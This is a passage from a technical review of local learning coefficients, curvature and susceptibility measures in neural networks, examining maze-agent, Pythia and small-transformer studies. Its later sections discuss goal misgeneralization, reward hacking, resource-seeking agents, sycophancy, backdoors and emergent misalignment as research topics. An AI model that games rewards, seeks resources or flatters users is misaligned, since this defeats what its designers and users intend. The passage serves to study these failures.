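| Hessian trace | Yes | Found some stages of training and partly separated the types of head |
| Fisher trace | No | Resembled the Hessian trace but was noisier |
| Hessian rank | No | Inconclusive and sensitive to the threshold |
| Ablation | Yes | Separated several types; one version gave a similar final order |

The Hessian trace was the strongest of the three curvature measures. It needed little tuning, and for individual heads in layer 0 it distinguished the current-token head and tracked some changes in the previous-token heads. In layer 1, though, head 1:6 fit as well with the multigram heads as with the other induction head. Noise in the curves also made some turning points hard to locate. The results on code were noisier still, and Wang and colleagues considered them inconclusive, partly because earlier runs with less computation had looked cleaner.

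They regard agreement between the Hessian trace and the refined LLC as informative because the two methods work differently. The trace uses second derivatives at one setting of the weights, while the LLC estimate uses slopes at many nearby settings. Mistakes in one are unlikely to be repeated in the other. But the two quantities are also related. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

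$$\frac12\,\frac{30\mu}{30\mu+200}$$

to the estimate at their settings. When $\mu$ is much smaller than 7, this is about $0.075\mu$, so shallow directions contribute in proportion to their curvature, just as they do to the trace. The measures differ mainly in steep directions. A curvature of 5,000, about the largest in this model during training, counts 50,000 times as much as a curvature of 0.1 in the Hessian trace, but only about 68 times as much in the LLC estimate. The cap on steep directions may be one reason why the LLC curves were clearer. Agreement between the two supports the sampling, but says little about whether the estimate captures anything beyond curvature.

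The test of the Hessian rank was less fair. In one version, Wang and colleagues counted only curvatures above 500, which excludes many directions that still affect the loss. In another, they set the threshold at 7% of the largest curvature, so the threshold changed during training. Neither version followed the known stages of training. Wang and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the difficulty of estimating the rank, so the result does not show that the rank itself is uninformative.

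Ablation was a stronger alternative to the refined LLC. The paper tested setting a head's output to zero, replacing it with its average, and replacing it with its output on a different text, which is called resampling ablation. By the end of training, resampling ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC did, and the Hessian traces gave a similar order. Ablation also generally takes less compute. For someone who only wants to rank the heads of this finished model, the refined LLC seems to add little.

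Ablation was better than the refined LLC at showing that head 0:0 had an unusual role early in training. Over the course of training, the refined LLC distinguished head 1:6 and the current-token head more clearly, and it showed head 0:0 becoming an ordinary multigram head.

Ablation and the refined coefficient give the heads nearly the same final order, so the results in this model can't easily separate complexity from importance. Ablation measures how much the model depends on a head, and a head can be essential while doing something very simple. The clearest evidence that the coefficient tracks complexity would be a component that has a large effect when disabled but a low coefficient because its job is simple. A mouse's tendency to head for the corner could be such a case, since it would affect almost every move.

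### A test in a model with a billion weights

Wang and colleagues released their study in 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They used a small model, so their results don't show whether the same relationship holds in larger networks. Ji and colleagues later made a much larger comparison in Pythia-1B, measuring all 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs at 154 points in training.

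Ji and colleagues chose the task of closing nested brackets because the correct procedure is known. A program can keep a list of the brackets still open, called a stack, and close the most recent one. Pythia-1B had learned the task only partly. With four kinds of bracket, its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a bracket should close. Most of its mistakes were opening brackets, which are often also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

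Their interventions identified a circuit of 26 components that represent the brackets, update the stack and produce the answer. Removing the directions that carried the stack from the components that write it reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the circuit uses a stack, and it provided an independent account to compare with the geometry.

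### Curvature in place of the exact coefficient

Ji and colleagues define the coefficient of each component as its weight-refined LLC, scored on bracket strings against the model's own predictions. What they actually measure is a related quantity, a finite-tolerance estimate that depends almost entirely on curvature. For a quadratic loss, their estimate is

$$q=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i},$$

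where $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, $\tau$ plays the part of $n\beta$, and $r$ controls how far the weights may move. It is the many-weight version of the one-weight formula. When $\tau r^2$ is small, $q$ is proportional to the Fisher trace, the total curvature. When $\tau r^2$ is large, each direction with curvature well above $1/(\tau r^2)$ contributes about one half, so $q$ approximately counts the constrained directions.

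The count kept growing as $\tau r^2$ increased, whereas it would have levelled off if it were approaching a fixed coefficient. Each tenfold increase in $\tau r^2$ from 10,000 to a million multiplied the typical count by about four, and the next two multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. The network has directions of almost every degree of steepness, so there is no natural point at which to stop counting. The numbers in this study therefore describe the model at a chosen tolerance and are not measurements of the exact refined LLC.

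The study also found little beyond curvature at the scale where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. At $\tau r^2=10{,}000$, the first correction for a non-quadratic loss typically made up only 0.032% of the estimate. In these measurements, the LLC's theoretical advantage for directions such as $w^4$ made almost no practical difference.

### How well the geometry matched the circuit

Ji and colleagues ranked the components at the end of training in two ways, by their estimates and by how much the predictions changed when each component's output was set to zero. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 would mean no relationship.

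| Components and data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 144 components, bracket strings | 0.64 |
| Attention heads only, bracket strings | 0.51 |
| MLPs only, bracket strings | 0.80 |
| All 144 components, brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Attention heads only, brackets in natural text | −0.18 |

The agreement on bracket strings is substantial, but it mostly shows that curvature agrees with ablation, because at the settings used for this comparison the estimate ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. On natural text, the agreement nearly disappeared. The two tests were not equally demanding, since Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit on artificial strings, and the natural text contained only 177 positions to score, compared with 5,493 in the strings.

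The units of the weights also had a large effect. The main comparison scaled each movement by the typical size of the weights. When every weight could instead move by the same absolute amount, the correlation with ablation rose to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the size of the movements, so the improvement can't be attributed to units alone. Still, anyone comparing goals this way would have to justify the choice of units before seeing which goal came out as more complex.

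During training, a component's Fisher trace tended to change at the same time as the effect of disabling (ablating) that component. The typical correlation was 0.51 after adjustment for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But comparing a component's Fisher trace with the typical ablation curve of the whole model gave 0.50, so most of the agreement came from changes shared across the network. The correlation with a component's own ablation effect was only slightly higher for the 26 circuit components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49), and would not have helped much in finding the circuit.

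The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effects and 0.13 with the typical curve. The measure worked mainly for components outside the circuit, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow more influential along directions that are already constrained, which raises the total curvature without adding to the count.

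That result matters for measuring goals. Suppose training makes a mouse's weak preference for the cheese much stronger without changing the mechanism behind it. The count of constrained directions might hardly change. That would be reasonable for a measure of complexity, but the count would then be a poor guide to when the goal begins to control the mouse's behaviour.

A component's measurement can also change because of changes elsewhere in the network. Ji and colleagues examined this by combining weights from neighbouring points in training and dividing each change in the Fisher trace among its sources. The component's own weights accounted for about 21% of the change. Earlier parts of the network, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network for 44%. A rising curve for an attention head therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the head has learned anything new.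 The curves in the smaller model could include the same effect, because the weights outside the head also changed between measurements.

Measuring components one at a time did not detect redundancy between them. The sum of the Fisher traces of the eight heads in layer 0 had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of ablating all eight together. Measures of how pairs of components interact did somewhat better than chance, with correlations of about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for comparable pairs elsewhere. This is too weak to identify a redundant mechanism reliably.

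### Samples that left the trained model behind

Ji and colleagues also tested SGLD, the sampler behind most earlier estimates. They defined a region in which the model's predictions barely changed and checked whether the samples stayed inside it. With settings from a standard software library, all 48 chains ended outside it. The weights typically moved by about three times their usual size or more. In most of these cases the estimate was negative, because the sampler had reached weights that did better than the trained model on its small set of bracket strings.

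In their own large sweep across training, they used a much smaller $n\beta$, and the random noise at each step was about 100,000 times stronger than the pull of the loss. When they sampled the whole model at the end of training, its loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6. With the loss removed from the sampler, it rose to 11.6, so the samples reflected the noise much more than the task. Keeping the weights inside the region would have required a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss would also have had almost no influence.

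These results do not invalidate every estimate in a large transformer. Ji and colleagues scored only closing brackets in a small set of strings, whereas ordinary text constrains a language model in many more ways. Urdshals and colleagues found that whole-model estimates in Pythia predicted how coarsely its weights could be rounded, so those estimates were informative. Even the samples that strayed far from Pythia-1B's trained weights carried some information. Their estimates rose during training as the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, a trend that none of the more local measures followed. But the estimates and this representation did not change together from one checkpoint to the next, and a rough match in long-term trends is weak evidence about any single component.

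## What has been measured in systems whose goals are known?

To test a measure of goal complexity, researchers need agents whose possible goals they specified in advance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built such a setting from the mouse and the maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The true goal gives the mouse a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner. Elliott and colleagues then removed the inner walls and estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the mouse's network at different stages of training. Their estimates cover the whole network, and they leave weight-refined LLCs for single layers to future work.

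### How much evidence the mouse needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese, as when the cheese is in the corner. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training, then tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes. Under ordinary training, the agents still headed for the corner unless at least about 10% of their training mazes were distinguishing. In a variant where the proxy goal was a dish instead of a corner, 1% was enough.

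That difference is consistent with a bias towards simplicity, since a dish and a piece of cheese are the same kind of target, while reaching a fixed corner may need a simpler mechanism than reaching either. But nobody measured the complexity of these agents, and the two games differ in other ways.

A theorem explains why a few mazes that distinguish the goals may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the mazes distinguish the goals, a pure corner-seeker loses at most $\varepsilon$, so training can stop there. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out, and the LLC is a candidate for accounting for it.

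Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the reward a policy obtains. A mouse that seeks the corner has high regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so a training method that favors high-regret mazes will choose more of those. When 1% of the mazes in the original pool distinguished the two goals, every such method they tried taught the mouse to seek the cheese. The strongest method worked in all three of their games even when only 1 maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. It calculated the best achievable reward in each maze exactly and estimated only the mouse's reward from play. Methods that estimated both from play were less reliable, and one did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests.

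### Putting regret in place of loss

A language model's loss compares its predictions with the right answers. An agent has only rewards, and its own moves determine which situations it meets. Elliott and colleagues therefore rebuild the theory on regret. Let $r(\tau)$ be the return of an episode $\tau$, its total reward with later rewards counting for less, and let $q_w$ be the distribution of episodes that the policy with weights $w$ produces. The regret is

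$$G(w)=R_{\max}-R(w),\qquad R(w)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim q_w}[r(\tau)],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest expected return the network can reach.

A Bayesian learner needs probabilities, so Elliott and colleagues use a known correspondence between control and prediction, in which probability falls exponentially with cost. The cost of an episode is $g(\tau)=V^*(s_0)-r(\tau)$, where $V^*(s_0)$ is the best expected return from its starting position. The recorded episodes also come from earlier versions of the policy, with weights $w_i$, so each one gets a factor $\rho_i$ for how much more or less likely the candidate policy is to produce it:

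$$G_n(w)=\frac{\rho_1\,g(\tau_1)+\dots+\rho_n\,g(\tau_n)}{n},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{q_w(\tau_i)}{q_{w_i}(\tau_i)}.$$

If the old policy moved left with probability 0.5 and the candidate would do so with probability 0.8, an episode consisting of that one move has weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the learner doesn't need a model of the environment. The generalized posterior is proportional to $e^{-nG_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $\varphi$ is the prior.

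The theorem gives the free energy of a small region $U$ around a suitable minimum $w_0$:

$$F_n(U)=nG_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n+o_P(\log n).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC of the regret, $n$ is the number of episodes, and the last term is small compared with $\log n$. The same trade-off holds as in supervised learning, with regret in place of loss.

The main assumption is that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds if moves have deterministic effects and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails for a bet that pays 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, because the expected return is 1 but a winning episode earns 2. Elliott and colleagues measure the shortfall from the best expected return for each starting position, so that an episode doesn't appear to beat the optimum because of where it started. At a discount factor of 0.98, which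 multiplies a reward by 0.98 for each step of delay, a mouse that starts next to the cheese can earn 1, while one that starts 20 steps away can earn at most 0.68. If both were compared with a single average over starting positions, the first mouse would appear to do better than optimal.

For a minimum that isn't optimal, the theorem needs a further condition that limits how much the cost estimates can vary near that minimum. Elliott and colleagues say this condition must be verified in each case. The theorem also requires the network to be an analytic function of its weights.

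The network in the experiment doesn't quite satisfy these assumptions. Its ReLU units are not analytic because they have a kink. Its softmax gives every move a nonzero probability at any finite weights, so the network can approach an optimal policy but never reach one. The theorem also concerns local minima, and the suboptimal policies may not be local minima. If the cheese is one step to the right and the policy goes only up or left, slightly raising the probability of moving right lowers the regret. Such a policy can be at a local minimum only if no small change to the weights makes that adjustment.

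The unit of reward creates another difficulty. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret gaps by ten, so the idealised learner abandons a simple policy after fewer episodes. But Elliott and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales its steps, so the change would barely affect their training.

### Three phases in an open grid

The environment is a 13-by-13 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 121 cells for the mouse and the cheese. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted for each step it takes. In training, the cheese appears in a random cell with probability $\alpha$ and in the top left corner otherwise. The main runs used $\alpha=0.6$, so 40% of episodes came from the corner distribution, although one figure caption in the paper gives about a third.

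The mouse's network has 15 convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image of the grid, followed by a few ordinary layers. The layer sizes imply about 197,000 weights. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes each move more likely in proportion to the reward that follows. Training took about 8,100 updates, each using 9,600 parallel runs of up to 64 steps.

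The policy changed in jumps, with long plateaus between them. Elliott and colleagues identified a phase when the policy came within a fixed distance of one of several ideal behaviours. They estimated the LLC at six points in each phase, across 25 runs that differed only in the random seed, and averaged the interior points. The regrets in the table are calculated from the rules of the game for a mouse that follows each behaviour exactly. The best possible average return is about 0.86.

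| Phase | Behaviour | Regret | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | Heads for the corner, through the cheese when possible | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimates jumped at each transition as the regret dropped. Elliott and colleagues had predicted this pattern, which they call opposing staircases. A change in the overall size of the weights can't easily explain the jumps, because the weight norm rose smoothly from about 70 to 77.

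The timing agrees less well with the theory. Elliott and colleagues also trained agents at four values of $\alpha$ and three discount factors $\gamma$, with 14 or 15 seeds for each combination. For the move from phase 1 to phase 2b, they fitted the number of updates as

$$-180.2+687.9\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma},$$

with $R^2=0.993$. At a discount factor of 0.98, this gives about 850 updates for $\alpha=0.4$ and 1,060 for $\alpha=0.7$. But the regret gap between the two phases grows with $\alpha$, from about 0.12 to 0.15, because a phase 2b mouse finds randomly placed cheese more often. Unless the gap in complexity grows as well, the free energy formula predicts an earlier switch at higher $\alpha$, and the observed switch came later.

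### Would a Bayesian mouse ever head for the corner?

The measured values allow a more direct check of the formula. Ignoring the smaller terms, the idealised learner prefers the phase with the lowest value of

$$\frac{n}{\log n}\,G+\lambda.$$

Phase 2b becomes better than phase 1 once $n/\log n$ exceeds the rise in the LLC divided by the fall in regret, which is about 700. Phase 3 becomes better than phase 2b once $n/\log n$ exceeds about 540, so it is already better than both by the time phase 2b overtakes phase 1. A Bayesian learner with these coefficients would switch directly from random moves to seeking the cheese after about 5,000 episodes, and would never prefer heading for the corner.

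A comparison by Elliott and colleagues supports the same conclusion. To check that the LLC was not just a linear function of regret, they compared how much it rose per unit of regret removed in the two transitions. Across the 23 runs with all three phases, it rose more per unit in the first transition ($p\approx0.0001$). This rules out a linear relationship, and it is also the condition under which the formula never selects phase 2b.

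Given the error bars, phase 2b could still be the preferred choice for a range of $n$. That would require the true coefficient of phase 3 to be above about 390 instead of the estimated 329, and there is reason to suspect that the estimate is too low. The length of the plateaus is harder to reconcile with a Bayesian preference for simplicity. Elliott and colleagues suggest matching $n$ to the number of episodes seen in training, and a single update used more than 5,000. In their example run, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. The formula omits constant terms that could delay the switch, and Elliott and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement. The simplest explanation is that the dynamics of gradient training, not this preference, kept the mouse on the plateau for so long.

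### How far the samples strayed

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC with a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight. They ran five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 starting positions per step, an $n\beta$ of 1,000, a localization strength of 200 and a step size of one millionth. In the one-weight example, these settings give an LLC estimate of 0.45 for the loss $a^2$, which is much closer to the true value of 0.5 than the estimate from the settings used on attention heads.

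They chose the settings to avoid three problems:

1. The sampler can find weights that perform better than the trained network, so that sampling turns into further training. This happens when the pull towards the trained weights is weak, $n\beta$ is high and the steps are small.
2. It can wander off to policies no better than an arbitrary one. A language model's loss keeps rising as its predictions get worse, but regret has a maximum, so samples that far away carry little information. The cause is a weak pull with low $n\beta$ and large steps.
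3. It can stay so close to the trained network that noise hides any rise in regret, because the pull is strong and $n\beta$ is low.

The second problem may remain. With $n\beta$ at 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies averaged 0.33 more regret than the trained network, a difference equal to 38% of the best possible return. The samples around a cheese-seeking mouse were, on average, almost as bad as a mouse that heads for the corner, whose regret is 0.37. The samples around phase 2b averaged about 0.50 regret, close to the 0.51 of phase 1.

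These matches may be a coincidence, or the estimates may largely reflect how much return a mouse loses when noise makes it revert to a cruder behaviour. A better policy has more return to lose, so its estimate could be higher even if its weights were no more tightly constrained.

With a coefficient of 329, $n\beta$ would have to be about 33,000 for the samples' regret to average, say, just 0.01 above the trained network's. Elliott and colleagues report results at only one temperature, so it is unknown whether the gaps between the phases would persist if the allowed rise in regret were smaller. Repeating the estimates would be slow, because each checkpoint took about five hours on a graphics processor.

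### Is the corner the simpler goal?

The order of the estimates in the table is consistent with heading for the corner being a simpler goal than finding the cheese. But the two phases differ in more than their goals, so the order alone doesn't establish that the corner goal is simpler.

When the cheese is above a phase 2b mouse, to its left, or both, the mouse takes a path through the cheese, so its network must represent something about where the cheese is. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse goes to the corner. One can describe this mouse as wanting the corner and picking up cheese on the way, or as wanting the cheese but not having learned to move right or down. Both descriptions predict the same moves in every position on the grid.

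To reach phase 3, the network has to detect cheese on all sides and use two more directions of movement. The rise of about 200 in the LLC reflects these skills as well as any change of goal. A few runs also passed through an intermediate phase, in which the mouse behaved optimally in half of the possible arrangements. In one version of this phase, the mouse had learned to move down but still never moved right. The network seems more likely to have learned one skill in two steps than to have changed its goal twice.

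The LLC also changed when the goal and the skill apparently did not. In every run, it declined gradually during phase 3, while the policy and its regret stayed nearly the same. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Another possibility is that the network was becoming more certain of its moves. If one move has a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, a small nudge to the weights is less likely to change what the mouse does, so the estimate falls. The weights also grew steadily, which would have a similar effect because a nudge of the same size then matters less. Whatever the cause, comparing the LLCs of two goals could give a result that depends on how long each agent had been training.

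Elliott and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in a side experiment. They estimated the LLC of networks trained on the mixed data with $\alpha=0$, so that the cheese was always in the corner. This is in effect a data-refined LLC, although it still covers all the weights. In these episodes, a phase 2b mouse and a phase 3 mouse both take a shortest path to the corner. Both have zero regret, so neither has more return to lose than the other, and phase 2b is now at a minimum. The two behaviours were tied in the same way in the original mouse's training. If the theory explains that mouse's preference for the corner, phase 2b should have the lower coefficient on these data.

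The estimates were too noisy to settle this. The transition between the phases often appeared as a spike or a sudden change in slope, even though the regret on these data did not change. But within each phase, the values varied much more over time and between runs than the estimates on the training distribution did. Elliott and colleagues suggest that better sampler settings might help, but did not pursue this. Even a clear difference would leave the problem of skill, because a phase 3 network contains machinery for moving right and down that it never uses in these episodes. Changes to the weights could activate that machinery and send the mouse the wrong way.

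### From the grid to misaligned agents

Elliott and colleagues argue from their results that an early policy may be a different solution altogether from later ones, which persists because it is simpler. This challenges a common picture of training, in which early policies are rough versions of later ones and training fails to reach the best policy only for lack of computing power.

The paper applies this to alignment by supposing that a policy is safe only if its regret is within $\delta G$ of the optimum. An idealised learner that has seen $n$ episodes can still prefer an unsafe policy if that policy's LLC is lower by more than $n\,\delta G/\log n$. A guarantee that covers only policies close to the optimum then gives no protection, since training might stop before reaching one.

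They write that goal misgeneralization is arguably an example. If training had stopped at update 2,000 in their example run, the designers would have had a mouse that heads for the corner. But that mouse was also failing in training, where a policy that follows phase 2b exactly misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes. Langosco and colleagues studied a mouse that did well in training and failed only when the cheese moved. A designer could detect the first failure by looking at the reward, but not the second. In the second case $\delta G$ on the training data is close to zero, so the argument holds only if the corner-seeker has a lower LLC at equal regret. The noisy side experiment did not settle whether it does.

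The paper extends the argument to reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Developers often train a reward model on human preferences and use its scores to train a language model. The reward model may learn that longer answers are better, because length is a simpler pattern than quality and predicts the preferences almost as well. Training the language model on these scores then amplifies the error. Elliott and colleagues make a similar suggestion about agents trained in many environments. Acquiring resources helps in most of them, and a network may represent that one strategy more simply than a separate one for each environment.

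| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An idealised learner can prefer a simpler policy with higher regret | Proved, under the stated assumptions |
| Training by reward moves from lower to higher LLC as regret falls | Observed in one small grid with whole-model estimates |
| The mouse heads for the corner for a time because that policy is simpler | Doubtful, since the measured values don't favour phase 2b at any $n$ |
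| At equal reward, the corner-seeker has the lower LLC | Unresolved, because the corner-only estimates were noisy |
| Reward models learn length because it is simpler than quality | No LLC measured |
| Agents seek resources because one general strategy is simpler than many | No LLC measured |

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps, which do not depend on the mouse's goal. The steps that concern goals have little direct support so far.

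### Refusal, sycophancy and backdoors

Some language model behaviours resemble goals more closely than bracket matching does. Models refuse harmful requests, and some flatter their users (sycophancy). A model with a backdoor switches to a different behaviour when its input contains a hidden trigger. A limited search of preprints found no study that estimated a refined LLC for any of these behaviours, or for deception or emergent misalignment. Such a study may exist, because the search did not look for deception by name or cover forums and news. The refined LLC studies it found concern components and text patterns rather than goals.

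The closest study concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether the same training could lead to a less harmful solution. They fine-tuned a language model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, with alignment rated by other language models. Such a pair could indicate two different solutions, one that confines the bad behaviour to finance and one that spreads it to other topics.

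Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference of this kind, and the largest gaps shrank as they collected more answers. In most of their other comparisons, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce broad misalignment. They also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, and therefore easier for training to reach.

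The LLC measures something close to stability under changes to the weights, so a lower coefficient for the broad solution would fit these findings. Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't show that the coefficient is lower, because they measured loss and behaviour but not the geometry around each solution. They also had no narrowly misaligned model at the same training loss to compare with the broad solution.

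## How do the coefficients respond when the training data change?

A susceptibility measures how a component of a network responds to a slight shift in the data. Refined LLC estimates depend on the average extra loss of sampled weight settings. If researchers mix a little code into the data, the sampler tends to draw slightly different settings, and the average changes. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average changes as code is added.

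The idea comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material magnetises in a weak field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, adapted it to neural networks. They mix the training distribution $q$ with another distribution $q'$:

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'.$$

For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C(w)=L(w)-L(w^*)$ be the extra loss on the original data when only the weights in $C$ vary. The susceptibility is

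$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0},$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the sampled settings. The sampler weights each setting by $e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}$, where $L^h$ is the loss on the mixture. Differentiating with respect to $h$ brings down a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on $q'$ minus the loss on $q$. The weights must still sum to one, and accounting for this turns the derivative into a covariance:

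$$\chi=-\big(\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi_C\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\Delta L).$$

All the samples come from the original data, so they can be reused for any number of new datasets. A new dataset can be as small as a single token in its context. Averaging the single-token values over a dataset should give the value for the whole dataset, up to a known factor. Baker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.958 between these averages and the whole-dataset values.

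### The link to refined coefficients

The refined LLC estimate on the mixture is $\hat\lambda(h)=n\beta\,\langle L^h(w)-L^h(w^*)\rangle_h$. Shifting the data changes both the settings that the sampler visits and the loss that scores them, so the derivative has two terms:

$$\frac{1}{(n\beta)^2}\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dh}=\chi+\frac{1}{n\beta}\big\langle\Delta L(w)-\Delta L(w^*)\big\rangle.$$

Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the covariance formula with a correction of order $1/n$, which includes the second term.

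That term can matter as much as the first. Suppose a component has one weight $a$, with loss $a^2$ on the original data and $2a^2$ on the new data. After multiplication by $(n\beta)^2$, the two terms are $-1/2$ and $+1/2$ when nothing pulls the samples towards the trained weight. They cancel because the exact coefficient is 1/2 on any mixture of the two datasets. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, they are about $-0.03$ and $+0.12$, so the refined LLC estimate rises even though the susceptibility is negative. Adding the new data keeps the sampled weights closer to the trained value, which lowers the extra loss on the original data, but it also increases the loss for any given departure from that value.

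A susceptibility is therefore best read as the change in a component's weight-refined quantity when the training data change but the quantity is still measured with the original loss. Its sign can differ from that of the change in the data-refined LLC.

### What a small shift avoids

A data-refined LLC requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss on the new data, but a network usually isn't at a minimum on conflict data. Baker and colleagues reduce this problem by changing only a tenth of the data, since a network near a minimum on the original distribution is more likely to be near one if the distribution changes only slightly.

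In the one-weight model, the trained weight is $a=0$, the original loss is $a^2$ and the loss on conflict data is $(a-1)^2$. The LLC estimate is −12 on the conflict data alone. On a mixture with 10% conflict data, it is about −0.007, which is much closer to zero but still negative because the minimum has moved to $a=0.1$. This shift doesn't affect the susceptibility, because its samples come from the original data. Here $\Delta L=1-2a$, which has no covariance with $a^2$ when the samples lie evenly on both sides of zero, so the susceptibility is 0.

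The susceptibility is well defined here, unlike the data-refined LLC. But it does not indicate that training on the conflict data would move the weight from 0 towards 1. If $a=0$ stood for a mouse that seeks the corner and $a=1$ for one that seeks the cheese, the susceptibility would not reveal the change in the mouse's goal, which is the difference that matters most.

### Positive and negative values

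The sign is easiest to interpret for single tokens. For example, weight changes that damage an induction head tend to raise the model's overall loss, and they also raise its loss on repeated sequences. The covariance is positive, so the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues call this "expression", meaning that the component helps to predict the token.

A positive value means that the changes which raise the overall loss make this token more likely. The component was making the token less likely, perhaps by raising the probability of another continuation. Baker and colleagues call this suppression. Both readings apply after subtracting each head's average over all tokens. The sizes of susceptibilities to different datasets are harder to compare, because a dataset that differs more from the original counts as a bigger shift.

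### Recovering known groups of heads

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer, 3-million-weight language model whose heads Wang and colleagues had already classified. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including patents, legal opinions and code, and measured every head's susceptibility to every token. This gave a response matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately to find the directions that account for most of the variation.

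| Component | Share of variation, layer 0 | Share of variation, layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond alike; separates word endings from word starts |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Separates the induction circuit from the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly matches the heads that close brackets |

The main result is the second component, which had one sign on the two induction heads and on the previous-token and current-token heads that feed them, and the opposite sign on the other 11 heads. The induction circuit expressed repeated sequences while the rest of the model suppressed them, and the reverse was true for word endings. The same split appeared in three more training runs. The analysis was not given the head groupings, though the researchers knew them when they interpreted the results. The third component matched brackets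 less closely, because it also included a head with no clear role in them.

The useful distinctions account for only a small part of the variation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the first component reflects the model's ability to divide text into words. The estimator may also contribute to this component. Baker and colleagues vary all the network's weights when they compute the average of $\Delta L$ in the covariance formula, but only the head's own weights for the other averages. The average of $\Delta L$ is therefore the same for every head, and it adds a shared pattern to every column. When all the weights vary, the loss can increase most on tokens that the model predicts well, and word endings are usually easier to predict than word starts.

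Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between single-token susceptibilities and the effect of disabling a head, in the two heads and two datasets they compared. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities carry new information. Noise could also explain the low correlation, but the susceptibilities recovered the induction circuit in four separate runs, which noise wouldn't do.

### Hundreds of patterns in a larger model

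In a larger model, researchers don't know the groups of tokens in advance. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights. They measured each head's susceptibility to 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 datasets, which gave every token a list of responses. They then looked for groups of tokens with similar lists.

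Their reason for expecting groups builds on Chen and Murfet's decomposition of text into patterns. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ label patterns in the contexts and in the continuations, the response to token $y$ after context $x$ is

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi.$$

The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much a pair of patterns accounts for $y$ following $x$, and depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore produce similar responses. Tokens that differ only in a pattern the model hasn't learned may do so too.

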